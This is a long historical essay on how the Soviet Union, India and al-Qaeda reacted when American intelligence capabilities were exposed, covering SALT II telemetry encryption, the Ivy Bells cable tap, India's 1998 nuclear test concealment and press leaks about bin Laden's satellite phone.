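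The response lag, counted from the first sale, would be about 27 months using Lindsey's date and roughly three years for re-entry data. It would be negative using the NSA's date, which falls before the sale. Historians can't tell from the available evidence whether the betrayal made the Soviets encrypt more missiles, or encrypt them sooner, than they would have anyway. They would need the Soviet orders, or at least an American list of encrypted flights by missile and channel. Robinson quoted an American weapons expert who said the Soviets had been working on another countermeasure ever since they discovered how much the United States depended on telemetry. The expert did not say when they discovered this, or whether they learned it from a spy or a diplomat.

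That countermeasure was a recoverable tape. Officials told Robinson that the Soviets were developing a capsule that would carry recorded telemetry, separate from the missile in flight, and parachute down with a homing beacon. Sensors on the warhead would also come down with a recorder. There would be no signal to intercept, so even the frequency shift would be lost.

### Encryption under SALT II

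SALT II, the treaty Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, depended on telemetry more than SALT I had. Photographs could show how many silos the Soviets had dug, but Johnson explains that the new limits defined missile types largely by range and payload. Analysts got those figures mostly from intercepted signals.

American officials disagreed over whether to raise encryption with the Soviets. The NSA opposed letting negotiators discuss specifics, because doing so would reveal what the agency could collect. According to the news report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, some officials accused the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, of exaggerating the importance of the test data and so endangering the treaty. The Soviets' continued encryption eventually forced the subject onto the agenda.

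The resulting rule left each side free to encrypt telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The treaty did not limit missile accuracy, so a government could encrypt accuracy data, but not the data the other side needed to check throw weight. The rule covered any deliberate denial of telemetry, with encryption only as an example, so it arguably also applied to the parachuted tapes. Robinson had written two months earlier that nothing in the draft specifically banned the tapes.

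Compliance depended on what the other side could already find out. Suppose the Soviets encrypted 20 of the 50 channels on a test. American analysts could not tell what was in those 20 channels, and Robinson's official asked how anyone could be certain that none of them mattered. If the United States objected, it would be admitting that it needed at least one of the missing measurements and could not get it any other way. If it stayed silent, Soviet analysts might conclude that the Americans had another source. A series of complaints over several years would show Moscow roughly what American receivers could and could not do.

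In *Engineer Memoirs*, an American participant in the talks describes the encryption terms that the United States accepted in December 1978 as a "Catch 22", presumably for this reason. Critics of the treaty soon used the problem against it. According to the news report *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, the people who first publicised the SS-18 encryption suggested that Moscow was already flouting what the negotiators had agreed. Senior officials disagreed about how many encrypted tests there had been.

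### The argument over the SS-25

The SS-25 was the hardest test of the rule. SALT II allowed each country one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviets chose the SS-24. They described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13, so its throw weight could differ from the SS-13's by no more than five per cent. An estimate with an error of ten per cent could not settle whether the missile was legal. Analysts needed good telemetry, but the Soviets had encrypted nearly all of the missile's telemetry.

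Gertz reports that when American diplomats protested, a Soviet member of the Standing Consultative Commission denied that his government had concealed the data. He added that neither side had strict obligations under SALT II, because the US Senate had never ratified it. A Soviet official also asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. Taken at face value, the request was reasonable, because the Soviets could not easily avoid impeding verification without knowing what data the Americans needed. The United States refused because an answer would have revealed the limits of its electronic collection.

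The *Washington Times* then printed part of what American diplomats had declined to tell the Soviets in a closed meeting in Geneva. The secret report that Gertz obtained stated that there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. The report assumed that Moscow already knew this. If so, the article did little further damage, although it gave Moscow confirmation, which is more useful than an assumption.

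Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence scholar at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the mistake came earlier. He thought American agencies had designed their satellites for a period of growing cooperation without thinking enough about what the Soviets would do once they learned something about them. This criticism of the planning seems fair, although better planning would not have let the agencies break a one-time code.

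### Exchanging the tapes

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, banned encryption of telemetry from ICBM and submarine-launched missile tests, with limited exceptions, whether or not the encryption impeded verification. It also banned jamming and the use of recoverable capsules to withhold data. Either country could now object to encryption without revealing which measurements it had lost.

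The treaty also required each country, after a test flight, to give the other magnetic tapes of all the telemetry its missile had broadcast, along with information for interpreting them. This spared the other side's analysts much of the work of guessing which channel was which. Interception was still useful because a government could check a tape against its own recording of the flight. But verification no longer depended on interception alone, and neither country had to disclose how good its receivers were. Some proposals for cooperative monitoring of AI chips rely on a similar exchange of data.

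START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011 and provided for a much smaller exchange of telemetry. The new treaty limited warheads and launchers but not throw weight, so telemetry mattered less for checking compliance. The two countries exchanged data on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year each, and each chose which of its own tests to include.

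Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and that June the United States stopped providing telemetry on its missile launches. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date its terms allowed, ending the obligation to exchange telemetry.

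## The Soviet discovery of the Ivy Bells cable tap

For most of the 1970s, in an operation called Ivy Bells, the United States kept a recording device beside a Soviet naval telephone cable at the bottom of the Sea of Okhotsk, between Kamchatka and the Siberian mainland. In January 1980 Ronald Pelton, who had left the NSA six months earlier, told Soviet officials about the tap and roughly where it was. American satellites first detected Soviet ships gathered over the site in 1981. The link between betrayal and response is clearer here than in the satellite cases, but the delay is harder to explain because Pelton had told the Soviets roughly where to look.

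### How the tap worked

The cable linked the submarine base at Petropavlovsk, on Kamchatka, with the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Vladivostok. Captain James Bradley of US naval intelligence suspected that such a line existed. As a boy on the Mississippi, he had seen signs warning boats not to anchor over underwater lines, and he guessed that the Soviets had put up similar ones (Blitz 2017, *Popular Mechanics*). The submarine USS *Halibut* scanned the Siberian coast, found signs telling fishermen to keep away, and located the cable within days.

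The tapped cable lay about 400 feet down, where the pressure is about 13 times that at the surface. At that pressure, the nitrogen in ordinary air dissolves in the blood and can disable or kill a diver. The U.S. Navy's divers breathed a helium mixture instead, which let them work on the bottom for hours.

The divers wrapped a connector around the cable without cutting the casing, so they caused no short circuit for Soviet engineers to investigate. The connector worked by induction, picking up the constantly changing magnetic field that a current carrying speech produces around a wire. The cable carried perhaps a dozen channels at once, and the first recordings were a jumble until technicians worked out how to separate the voices. According to Military.com's *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered*, the 20-foot device was designed to fall off and stay on the seabed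 if the Soviets raised the cable for repairs.

Submarines had to return to collect the tapes. According to Military.com they did so every month, but Blitz's figure of a couple of times a year seems more realistic for such a long and dangerous voyage. The NSA therefore heard conversations weeks or months after they took place. This delay made the recordings useless for warning of an attack, but they were still very useful for learning how the Soviet fleet operated.

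Soviet officers sent much of this traffic unencrypted. The Soviet Union claimed the Sea of Okhotsk as its own, barred foreign ships, and had placed listening devices on the seabed to detect intruders. Sherry Sontag, who co-wrote *Blind Man's Bluff*, a history of American submarine espionage, told Blitz that the Soviets did not hide the cable because they had no idea divers could reach it. Encryption would also have slowed them down. Bradley believed that Soviet cipher clerks had long backlogs and that commanders wanted a line they could use at once.

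### What Pelton told the Soviets

Pelton had worked at the NSA for 14 years and had written a 60-page guide to Soviet signals, according to Time's *Spilling Some Very Big Beans* (1986). He declared bankruptcy in April 1979 and resigned in July. He called the Soviet embassy in Washington on 14 January 1980 and visited the next day. The FBI recorded his calls but did not identify him for more than five years.

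Pelton chose to begin with this project because the Soviets could understand it without much technical discussion, according to *Eavesdropping System Betrayed* (Woodward and Tyler, 1986), a *Washington Post* article that draws mainly on FBI accounts. *Agent details Pelton's sale of spy secrets* (Gertz, 1986) cites trial testimony that he also told the Soviets about the equipment's design and size, purchases of parts, and some of the problems in using it.

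Before he left the embassy, Pelton shaved off his beard and dressed like the staff, and he rode past the FBI's watchers on an embassy shuttle bus. In October 1980 he flew to Vienna and spent several days answering written questions from the KGB. He went again in 1983. The Soviets paid him about $35,000 in total.

### Dating the response

The satellites saw several warships and a salvage ship anchored over the cable. The submarine USS *Parche* hurried to the site to recover the device, but its divers could not find it. Published accounts date these events only to 1981, so the response lag, counted from Pelton's visit on 15 January 1980, was between 11.5 and 23.5 months. Ice covers much of the Sea of Okhotsk in winter, so the ships probably came between June and October, which would narrow the range to roughly 17 to 21 months. The Soviets may have responded less visibly before then, such as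 by moving their most sensitive conversations to another line.

The year is uncertain because it comes from popular histories, not released records. Woodward and Tyler's sources said that the Soviets uncovered the operation after debriefing Pelton twice in Vienna. The second session was in 1983, so by that account the lag was at least three years. The earlier date seems more likely because it belongs to a specific sequence of events, and the *Post*'s sources may have been summarising loosely. But nobody has published the satellite photographs or *Parche*'s report.

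A cable repair could also have brought the ships to the area, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if one had required warships and a salvage ship at the very place Pelton had described, in a sea of 611,200 square miles. American officials did not know about Pelton in 1981, so they looked for other explanations. In the summer of 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had spoken to Pelton by telephone in 1980, defected to the United States and gave the FBI the lead it needed. Agents arrested Pelton that November.

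### Why it took so long

Pelton did not know exactly where the device was. According to Gertz, an FBI agent testified that Pelton claimed to know only "the general location" and drew a circle on a map. The mark he made for the FBI was off by a considerable distance, but he made it almost six years after his visit to the embassy and may have been more accurate in 1980. The Soviets knew where their own cable ran, so they only had to search along it. If Pelton was off by up to 50 kilometres in either direction, they had about 100 kilometres of cable to inspect for an object 20 feet long. That is slow work at a depth of 400 feet, but one good season might have been enough.

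Physical difficulty probably mattered more. An ordinary cable ship that hauled up the line would have found nothing, because the device would have dropped off. The Soviets needed divers or cameras that could work at that depth, and a vessel that could lift the device, which may be why they sent a salvage ship. If arranging this took most of 1980, ice would have delayed the expedition until the following summer. The depth and the design of the device are well documented, but there is no Soviet account of how the search was planned.

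There is also good evidence that the KGB officers who questioned Pelton in Vienna in October 1980 had no expertise in codes. They kept him for about 44 hours but learned less than they could have. This probably delayed Soviet understanding of what the NSA could do against their ciphers. It does little to explain the delay over the cable, which Pelton had chosen to tell them about because it took no such expertise to understand.

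The KGB certainly wanted to protect Pelton, since it went to some trouble to get him out of the embassy, but it is unclear whether it delayed the search for his sake. Unlike George Blake at the time of the Berlin tunnel, Pelton had already left his agency and could sell only what he remembered. The KGB therefore had less to lose if he was exposed once it had questioned him at length in Vienna. The ships arrived after that session, which suggests that the KGB may have waited but does not prove it.

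The Soviets could also have left the tap in place and used the line for deception, although, as in Berlin, faking the traffic would have meant telling more people about the tap. No evidence of this has appeared. But until 1985 the Americans had no reason to think the tapes might be unreliable from January 1980 onward, and no published study has re-examined the recordings made after that date.

### Warnings in the newspapers

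The Soviets could have read about American cable tapping five years before Pelton's visit. *Earlier Spy Reports Went Unprosecuted* (Lardner, 1986) recounts that in January 1974 the *Washington Post* described submarines that eavesdropped close to the Soviet coast. *Submarines of U.S. Stage Spy Missions Inside Soviet Waters* (Hersh, 1975), published in the *New York Times* on 25 May 1975, cited one source who said that the submarines could "plug into" Soviet communication cables on the ocean floor. Hersh gave this one sentence in a long article about a program called Holystone, and he did not name a cable or a sea.

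In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the President* (1975), Edward Levi singled out the cable claim as something the *Post* had not already printed. He warned that the government would have to prove the operation existed in any prosecution, which would put "an official stamp of truth" on the article.

The Navy wanted to continue the operations unless the Soviets reacted. Memoranda in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* (1975) file show that the next arrival in the operating area was due on 7 July, which gave officials about six weeks from publication to watch for a Soviet response. The Navy opposed any investigation that might attract publicity, and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, agreed. According to a memorandum of 31 May, the story had aroused little interest and a visible inquiry would lend it credence. These papers refer to Holystone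 in general and do not mention the Sea of Okhotsk, so the July visit may have had another purpose.

The Okhotsk tap apparently went on working for about six more years. The Soviets were certainly reading the American press. In March 1975, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, their ambassador sent Henry Kissinger a lengthy note about press reports on the *Glomar Explorer*. Pentagon officials also claimed that the 1974 *Post* article had led the Soviets to improve their offshore security, according to the Associated Press' *Experts say Soviets learned 'nothing new' from NBC show* (1986). The officials were angry with the *Post*, and the report does not say what the improvements were, but any that were made did not protect the cable.

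Hersh's article gave Soviet commanders very little to act on. Even if they believed an unnamed source, they would have had to inspect cables all along the Soviet coast, at depths they thought nobody could reach. Pelton described the equipment and indicated where it was, so they could check his claims with a single expedition.

After his conviction, Pelton told NSA interrogators that he had tried to sell his information to the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson before he approached the Soviets, and that Anderson had published it but never paid him. It is unclear what Anderson printed or whether any of it concerned the cable, so the lack of a known Soviet response proves little. If Anderson did describe the tap, it was compromised somewhat earlier than January 1980.

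### The *Washington Post* and General Odom

By September 1985 the *Post* reporter Bob Woodward had the details of the operation but not the name of the man who had betrayed it. Bradlee, the paper's executive editor, writes in *The Post and Pelton* (1986) that he did not consider publishing at that stage. After Pelton's arrest he concluded that the Soviets already had the whole story, and he changed his mind. On 5 December he and a colleague met Lieutenant General William Odom, the director of the NSA, and asked why Americans should not know what the Soviets knew. Bradlee also gave the officials a summary of earlier articles on underwater eavesdropping, starting with Hersh's.

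Odom answered that the Soviets did not know many aspects of the operation, and that the government could not tell exactly what they did know. The NSA had not yet been able to debrief Pelton fully, so Odom could not have listed what was still secret. Bradlee could not show that the Soviets already knew everything, either. Bradlee consulted two retired intelligence chiefs, Richard Helms of the CIA and Bobby Inman of the NSA, and both thought the Soviets probably knew everything in the story. Inman still advised against printing it. Helms gave no advice but warned that Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, might not have heard about the tap and might react unpredictably to reading about it.

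On 2 May 1986 the CIA director, William Casey, told Bradlee that he might recommend prosecuting the *Post*. President Reagan telephoned the paper's chairman, Katharine Graham, eight days later. The *Post* published its story on 21 May but left out the description of the technology. Bradlee explained in a statement that the paper had been "unable fully to judge the validity" of the officials' objections, and that its lawyers were also concerned (Los Angeles Times, *Washington Post Spy Story Altered After Reagan Call*). A week later, *Super-Secret Work Revealed* (Tyler and Woodward, 1986) named the Sea of Okhotsk.

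Bradlee was right about the Okhotsk tap, because the Soviets probably already had the device and a newspaper story could hardly have exposed it to them. His argument was weaker for other countries. When prosecutors acknowledged in open court that the NSA could decode some Soviet communications, the writer James Bamford told Tyler and Woodward that governments with similar cipher equipment might start to doubt their own security.

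Odom may also have wanted to protect other taps, a reason he could not give. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association reports that American submarines later tapped cables in the Barents Sea, off north-western Russia. A passage from *Blind Man's Bluff* in the blog post *Submarine intelligence on Able Archer* (2015) describes taps that recorded the Soviet navy throughout the alert that accompanied Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983. If the Okhotsk device was gone by 1981, these taps must have been somewhere else, most likely in the Barents. By then the Soviets had held an American tap for about two years, and apparently they had either not searched their northern cables or found nothing there. If any of those taps were still running in 1985, a detailed article about the device might have prompted another search.

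## Satellite evidence shown to India in 1995 and the nuclear tests of 1998

In December 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador protested and showed an Indian official a satellite picture of the site, and India did not test. In May 1998 India exploded several nuclear devices there, which surprised the CIA. The Soviet Union had learned about the KH-11, Rhyolite and the Okhotsk tap from people who sold secrets, whereas the United States chose to show India its evidence in the hope of preventing a test.

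### What the ambassador showed

India had tested once before, in May 1974. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) reports that the results were not good enough for building a reliable weapon, and that Indian scientists kept pressing for more tests. New preparations began in November 1995. On 10 December the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to have Ambassador Frank Wisner see A. N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao, and express "grave concerns". Burr (2013), who published this telegram with other declassified documents, writes that Wisner met Varma within a few days, showed him a satellite photograph of the site, and warned that a test would backfire on India.

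The telegram predates the meeting, so it cannot confirm that Varma saw a photograph. Burr's source for that is *Engaging India*, a 2004 memoir by Strobe Talbott, who was deputy secretary of state at the time of the meeting. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives a fuller version, drawn from a *New York Times* article of 25 May 1998, in which the Indians asked why Washington expected a test and Wisner showed them imagery of vehicles and equipment on the move. NDTV reported that the United States provided images to the Indian government. If India kept a copy, its specialists could have studied it for weeks, whereas Varma, a civil servant, might have seen a picture for only a few minutes. The documents Burr published include neither the photograph nor a record of the meeting, and the State Department withheld more than 20 others entirely.

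A few emails from the same week are the best evidence of what American analysts were looking for. The analysts were following the diagnostic cables, which run down the test shaft and carry measurements of the explosion. On 13 December one thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones joined together. Analysts also noted a mound of earth for covering the device once it was in the shaft, and many trucks and workers at another drilling site. They saw what was probably a satellite television truck, though it may have been there for encrypted communications. The analysts found the pictures "clear as mud", and by 15 December the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

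If Wisner's photograph was as sharp as the ones behind these emails, an Indian engineer could have learned from it that cables and piles of earth were visible from orbit. The shadows in a daylight picture would also have shown roughly when the satellite passed. Because the work had begun only in November, the Indians could conclude from the date of the protest that the Americans had needed no more than about six weeks to find it and be sure enough to complain.

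The story reached the press almost at once, when Tim Weiner reported in the *New York Times* on 15 December that satellites had detected increased activity at Pokhran. The State Department had wanted to avoid publicity because it would make backing down harder for Rao. Some Indians assumed that Washington had planted the article, but according to Burr, Weiner was following a lead from a non-government expert.

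### Whether the protest stopped a test

President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao, who said India would act responsibly, and Rao's foreign minister denied that India had planned a test. On 24 January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged a test unlikely. Its analyst thought it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

According to Best's report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), many observers credited the protest with preventing a test. However, the State Department's *Additional Testimony and Q's and A's for Congressional Briefing* (1995) suggests that American officials never thought Rao had decided to test, only that he was under great pressure to do so. Burr goes further and argues that Rao was not going to test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The protest may have prevented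 a test, or it may have given Rao one more reason not to test when he would probably have held off anyway.

The next attempt came in May 1996, when Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became prime minister for less than two weeks. He authorised a test but called it off because his government might not survive. American intelligence noticed extra activity at Pokhran that spring, and Washington again urged India not to test. But Fair, citing the historian George Perkovich, reports that the Americans missed that Indian scientists had placed at least one nuclear device in a shaft.

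### How India hid the 1998 preparations

Vajpayee returned to office on 19 March 1998. His government decided on 8 April to test nuclear devices and exploded three on 11 May, 33 days later. On 13 May India announced two more explosions, which foreign seismic stations did not register.

Clark describes how India hid the preparations. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking place by dawn, so that each morning's picture would match the previous day's. They hung camouflage netting over the shafts and covered the cables with sand and native plants. They used code words on the radio, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, claiming to attend conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to pass as maintenance crews. Even senior cabinet ministers did not know about the decision to test.

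Indian leaders also misled American diplomats. When Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited in April, they told him the government would first review its national security policy, which many observers expected to take years.

Clark takes the night work, the parked equipment, the netting and the buried cables from the same *New York Times* article of May 1998, and the code words from an Indian website's piece about a 2018 film of the story. He cites no participant's memoir for any of the concealment measures. He also reports, from an Indian newspaper article published days after the tests, that India disguised preparations for a small air-defence missile test at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles away, as a test of the longer-range Agni missile to draw the satellites there. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American inquiry, told reporters that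 he would not give that story much credence.

India's concealment measures closely match the signs that American analysts had discussed in December 1995. This is the best evidence that India learned from the protest what to hide, but it is not conclusive. Anyone preparing an underground test has vehicles, cables and a shaft to conceal, so Indian engineers might have taken much the same measures without seeing the photograph.

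### What India could find out for itself

India could have worked out when the satellites were coming without American help. Amateurs with binoculars and stopwatches had tracked American spy satellites for decades, and the satellites' orbits were available online. A week after the first explosions, Thomson (1998) used these data in *India evaded sypsats?* to list the passes over Pokhran between 6 and 11 May. The list included three KH-11-type satellites and two Lacrosse satellites, which carry radar instead of cameras.

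Thomson found gaps in satellite coverage of three to nearly eight hours, usually two a day. In Indian time, one ran from early afternoon into the evening, and the other began between about two and five in the morning. The explosions of 11 May came at 3:44 in the afternoon, an hour and three quarters after a KH-11 had passed and two and a half hours before a radar satellite was due. The timing may have been deliberate, as Fair believes much of the work was, but the gaps took up about half the period Thomson studied, so an explosion at a random time would have had about an even chance of falling in one.

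Darkness alone gave the crews limited protection, because the five satellites could collect images at night by infrared or radar. On the night of 6 May they made seven passes between about 8:30 p.m. and 2 a.m., so crews who knew the orbits would have done their most conspicuous work in the hours before dawn.

George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that India had also picked a season of frequent sandstorms. An Indian newspaper that Thomson quotes added that the storms erase tyre tracks and that daytime heat of up to 50°C hampers infrared sensors. Thomson had no weather records to check this against. Politics may explain the date better, since a government that decided in April and needed a month to prepare would test in May whatever the weather.

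India could also see Pokhran from above. *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert* (Gupta and Pabian, 1997) used commercial satellite images to locate the 1974 crater and found signs of recent unusual activity beside it. Outlook India's *Eyes In The Sky* reported these findings to Indian readers. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process* (Gupta and Pabian, 1998) compared French pictures from March 1995 and March 1996. The later one showed new security perimeters, a branching line on the ground and many more vehicle tracks. An Indian satellite photographed the same changes that April. The 1998 essay, finished before the tests, warned that governments could use such images to work out how to conceal their own preparations.

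The best commercial satellites of the time had a resolution of about five metres, enough to show a road or a cleared perimeter but not a cable. If Indian engineers learned from a picture that the Americans could follow individual cables, the picture was probably the one Wisner showed to Varma.

### What the Jeremiah inquiry found

Tenet gave Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out why the agencies had missed the tests. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he summarised it at a press conference on 2 June 1998.

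He put much of the blame on an assumption that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones. The BJP had promised in its manifesto to introduce nuclear weapons, but American analysts and policymakers expected it to drop the idea once it faced the economic cost. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, describes a CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggesting that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. The Indian government had already decided on 8 April to conduct a test.

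The apparent success of 1995 probably encouraged this mistake. American officials told Fair in 1999 that they had become confident in their mix of punishments and incentives, particularly after it seemed to work on Rao. The protest may therefore have weakened American warning, even if India learned nothing from it, by persuading officials that they could talk India out of testing.

Coverage was also thin. The agencies examined activity at Pokhran regularly but not constantly, according to Best, and Jeremiah said that only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. The agencies collected far more pictures than their staff could examine. They had little other intelligence because, according to press reports in Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), the CIA had failed to recruit any spies who knew India's nuclear intentions.

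*India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an official close to the CIA as saying there had been "zero warning". That may be slightly too strong, since Diamond (1998) reported that the first clear signs of a test emerged late on Sunday 10 May, Washington time. He also reported that earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert when those signs appeared. The devices exploded at 6:14 the next morning, so the concealment seems to have held until the last few hours.

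Ten of Jeremiah's analysts spent about five days reviewing the evidence and could piece together signs that something was happening. But similar activity had been going on at Pokhran since the early 1990s, and the signs were much easier to recognise once everyone knew that India had carried out the tests. India had also kept the site close to ready since 1995, so the crews had less work left to do in the open.

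A reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, and he said the two were about equal. He thought the earlier disclosures had probably hurt American intelligence a little. This modest estimate is more believable because the agencies would have found it convenient to blame the diplomats.

### Whether the protest was worth it

India tested almost 29 months after the protest. That interval is an upper bound on the response lag, and it mostly reflects Indian politics, because India had little to hide until a government was ready to test. Scientists placed a device in a shaft in May 1996, which suggests that they could conceal at least part of their work within five months of the protest. They might already have been able to do so before December 1995, though, since lowering a device into a shaft takes much less time than digging the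 shaft.

The harm done by the protest depends on what the United States could have done with a warning in 1998. Jeremiah doubted that it could have dissuaded Vajpayee, and several officials told Fair the same. A warning would at least have given Washington time to try to dissuade Pakistan, which tested its own weapons on 28 May, but Fair found that no one had planned for this. The surprise also weakened confidence that the United States could monitor a treaty banning nuclear tests, which the Senate was considering. If the protest stopped a test in 1995, it postponed Indian testing by more than two years, and probably Pakistani testing as well, which seems to outweigh the harm. The protest seems much less worthwhile if Rao was never going to test.

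Wisner might have been able to make his case with commercial images, without being as vague as American diplomats had been in the SS-25 dispute. Gupta and Pabian suggested that governments could present such images when they asked for an explanation, and so keep their own satellites' capabilities secret. The images would have cost only $1,000 to $5,000 each, but one too coarse to show the cables might not have convinced anyone in New Delhi.

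Jeremiah accepted that intelligence is only worth having if governments use it, and that using it will sometimes reveal which signs analysts rely on. He advised looking for other signs as soon as that happens. After December 1995, analysts could have assumed that India would bury its cables, and could have paid more attention to people. For example, Vajpayee met one of India's leading weapons scientists days before he took office in 1998, and another the day after.

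## Press reports and terrorists' communications

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles hit a camp in Afghanistan where Washington hoped to kill Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The next day, the *Washington Times* mentioned that he used satellite phones. American officials later said that the article made him give up his phone, and that the United States thereby lost its best chance of finding him before the attacks of September 2001. But the missile strike had already given him reason to change his habits.

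### The accusation

Martin Sieff's article was a profile of bin Laden, compiled largely from earlier reports. WNYC Studios found the relevant words in the article's 22nd paragraph: bin Laden "keeps in touch with the world via computers and satellite phones". It did not mention American surveillance of the phones.

In a 2002 book, Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, former National Security Council staff members, blamed the article and wrote that bin Laden stopped using the phone "instantly". The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, later concluded that al-Qaeda's leaders had "stopped using a particular means of communication almost immediately after a leak" to the paper. In October 2005 the Commission's vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, went further and told an audience that the leak had revealed American tracking of the phone, according to The Washington Times (2005). President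 George W. Bush repeated the story that December while criticising the *New York Times* for revealing a secret eavesdropping programme.

Within days, two journalists had examined the story and found little to support it. Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post* called it an urban myth. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Jack Shafer of *Slate* was willing to believe that al-Qaeda read the *Washington Times* but wanted "a stronger chain of causation" before blaming the paper. On 21 December the White House withdrew the charge. Its spokesman said Hamilton accepted that the Commission would not have singled out the paper had it known of earlier reports about the phone. This cleared the *Washington Times* but left open whether another press report had caused the damage.

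Explaining where the story came from, Benjamin told WNYC that he remembered no formal briefing about the article. He said that in the rush after the embassy bombings and the missile strikes, everyone in the government was saying that they had lost a fantastic source because of it. He added that Simon remembered it the same way, but the two were colleagues who heard the same talk in the same office, so they are not independent sources. The Commission may have had better evidence, since its report cited three sources. One is identified only by an initial, and nobody has published what that person said.

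### What bin Laden already knew

Bin Laden's associates bought the phone on 1 November 1996 because he had moved to Afghanistan and needed a way to reach his followers abroad. It used the commercial Inmarsat satellites. Anyone could listen in with a home-made antenna and a cheap scanner, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and experts doubted that bin Laden was unaware of American eavesdropping.

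Al-Qaeda's behaviour supports them. Some of the calls to London went to public phone boxes by prior arrangement. In an intercepted call before the bombings, an al-Qaeda member in Nairobi passed on the satellite phone's number in two halves, pretending it belonged to a doctor who had moved his clinic. The journalist Peter Bergen met one of bin Laden's associates in London in early 1997. In *Sarah Sanders is wrong*, Bergen (2018) recalls the man volunteering that bin Laden communicated by radio and generally avoided satellite phones because intelligence agencies could monitor them. Bin Laden often had subordinates make the calls. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also followed the case of the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, who was killed in April 1996 by a Russian missile that homed in on his satellite phone.

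They may still have underestimated what the Americans could do. The Center for Public Integrity suggests that bin Laden may not have known that NSA satellites could pinpoint his position whenever the phone was logged on to the network. The Dudayev case should have warned him, though he may have thought that only a nearby aircraft could locate a phone. If he did not know about the satellites' ability, he could not have learned of it from the *Washington Times* article, which did not discuss location, but he might have inferred it from missiles landing where he had recently made calls.

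### The order of events

The press had reported the phone's existence well before 1998. According to Glenn Kessler, the first report came in 1996 from the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and the second came from bin Laden himself. The mailing-list post *Bin Laden satphones* adds that CNN mentioned the phone again on the day of the missile strikes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1996 | A Russian missile kills Dudayev |
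| 1996 | First press reports that bin Laden uses a satellite phone |
| 1 November 1996 | Associates buy the phone that investigators later trace |
| March 1997 | Bin Laden gives CNN an interview in Afghanistan |
| 7 August 1998 | Al-Qaeda bombs the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people |
| 15 August | A Knight-Ridder story in nine local papers mentions intercepts of bin Laden's network |
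| 17 August | The *Washington Post* reports intercepted messages among his associates |
| 20 August | CNN mentions the phone; American missiles hit targets in Afghanistan and Sudan |
| 21 August | The *Washington Times* and *USA Today* mention the phone |
| 29 August | CBS reports that a satellite lost in an explosion was meant to track bin Laden |
| September | British police arrest Khalid al-Fawwaz, who paid for the phone's airtime |
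| About October | Bin Laden stops using the phone, according to the *Sunday Times* |

Blaming the *Washington Times* requires explaining why its article affected bin Laden when earlier ones had not. *USA Today* carried the same detail on its front page the same day. A week later, CBS Evening News' *Exploded Satellite Was To Track Osama Bin Laden* (1998) warned far more directly of American interest in his whereabouts.

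The missile strikes also explain the Commission's own account better than the newspaper report does. Besides the lost communications, the Commission reported that bin Laden had begun unpredictably changing where he slept and had added bodyguards, precautions that someone who feared another attack would take. Bergen and Glenn Kessler also think the strikes explain why the communications stopped.

### Another newspaper

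Ronald Kessler, an investigative reporter who disagrees with Glenn Kessler on this question, says the press was at fault but officials named the wrong newspaper. He wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that CIA officials told him the agency blamed the *Washington Post* article of 17 August. The article cited Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA counterterrorism official, who said he knew of intercepted communications in which bin Laden's associates claimed credit for the bombings and congratulated one another. Within a few days, bin Laden and his people had stopped using their phones.

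This is a better hypothesis than the Commission's. The *Post* article disclosed that the United States was intercepting al-Qaeda's messages and gave a recent example, so readers in Afghanistan would have learned that particular conversations were no longer private. The hypothesis also fits the testimony of Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, who told Congress that al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using a phone after press reports of American intercepts. The *Washington Times* had reported no intercepts. CIA officials, unlike journalists, could have looked up when the phone stopped being used.

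But Ronald Kessler gives no date for the last call and cites no message in which anyone in al-Qaeda mentions the *Post*. He reports that the CIA dismissed the Knight-Ridder story of 15 August because it was vaguer, had no named source and appeared in smaller papers. That story also described congratulatory messages, however, so it differed only slightly from the *Post*'s. The CIA officials also believed that bin Laden would have kept using the phone after the missile strikes if the press had not reported on it. They may have had reasons, but this is a judgement about something that never happened. Cannistraro wrote to the *Post* that he had no current access to intelligence collection methods.

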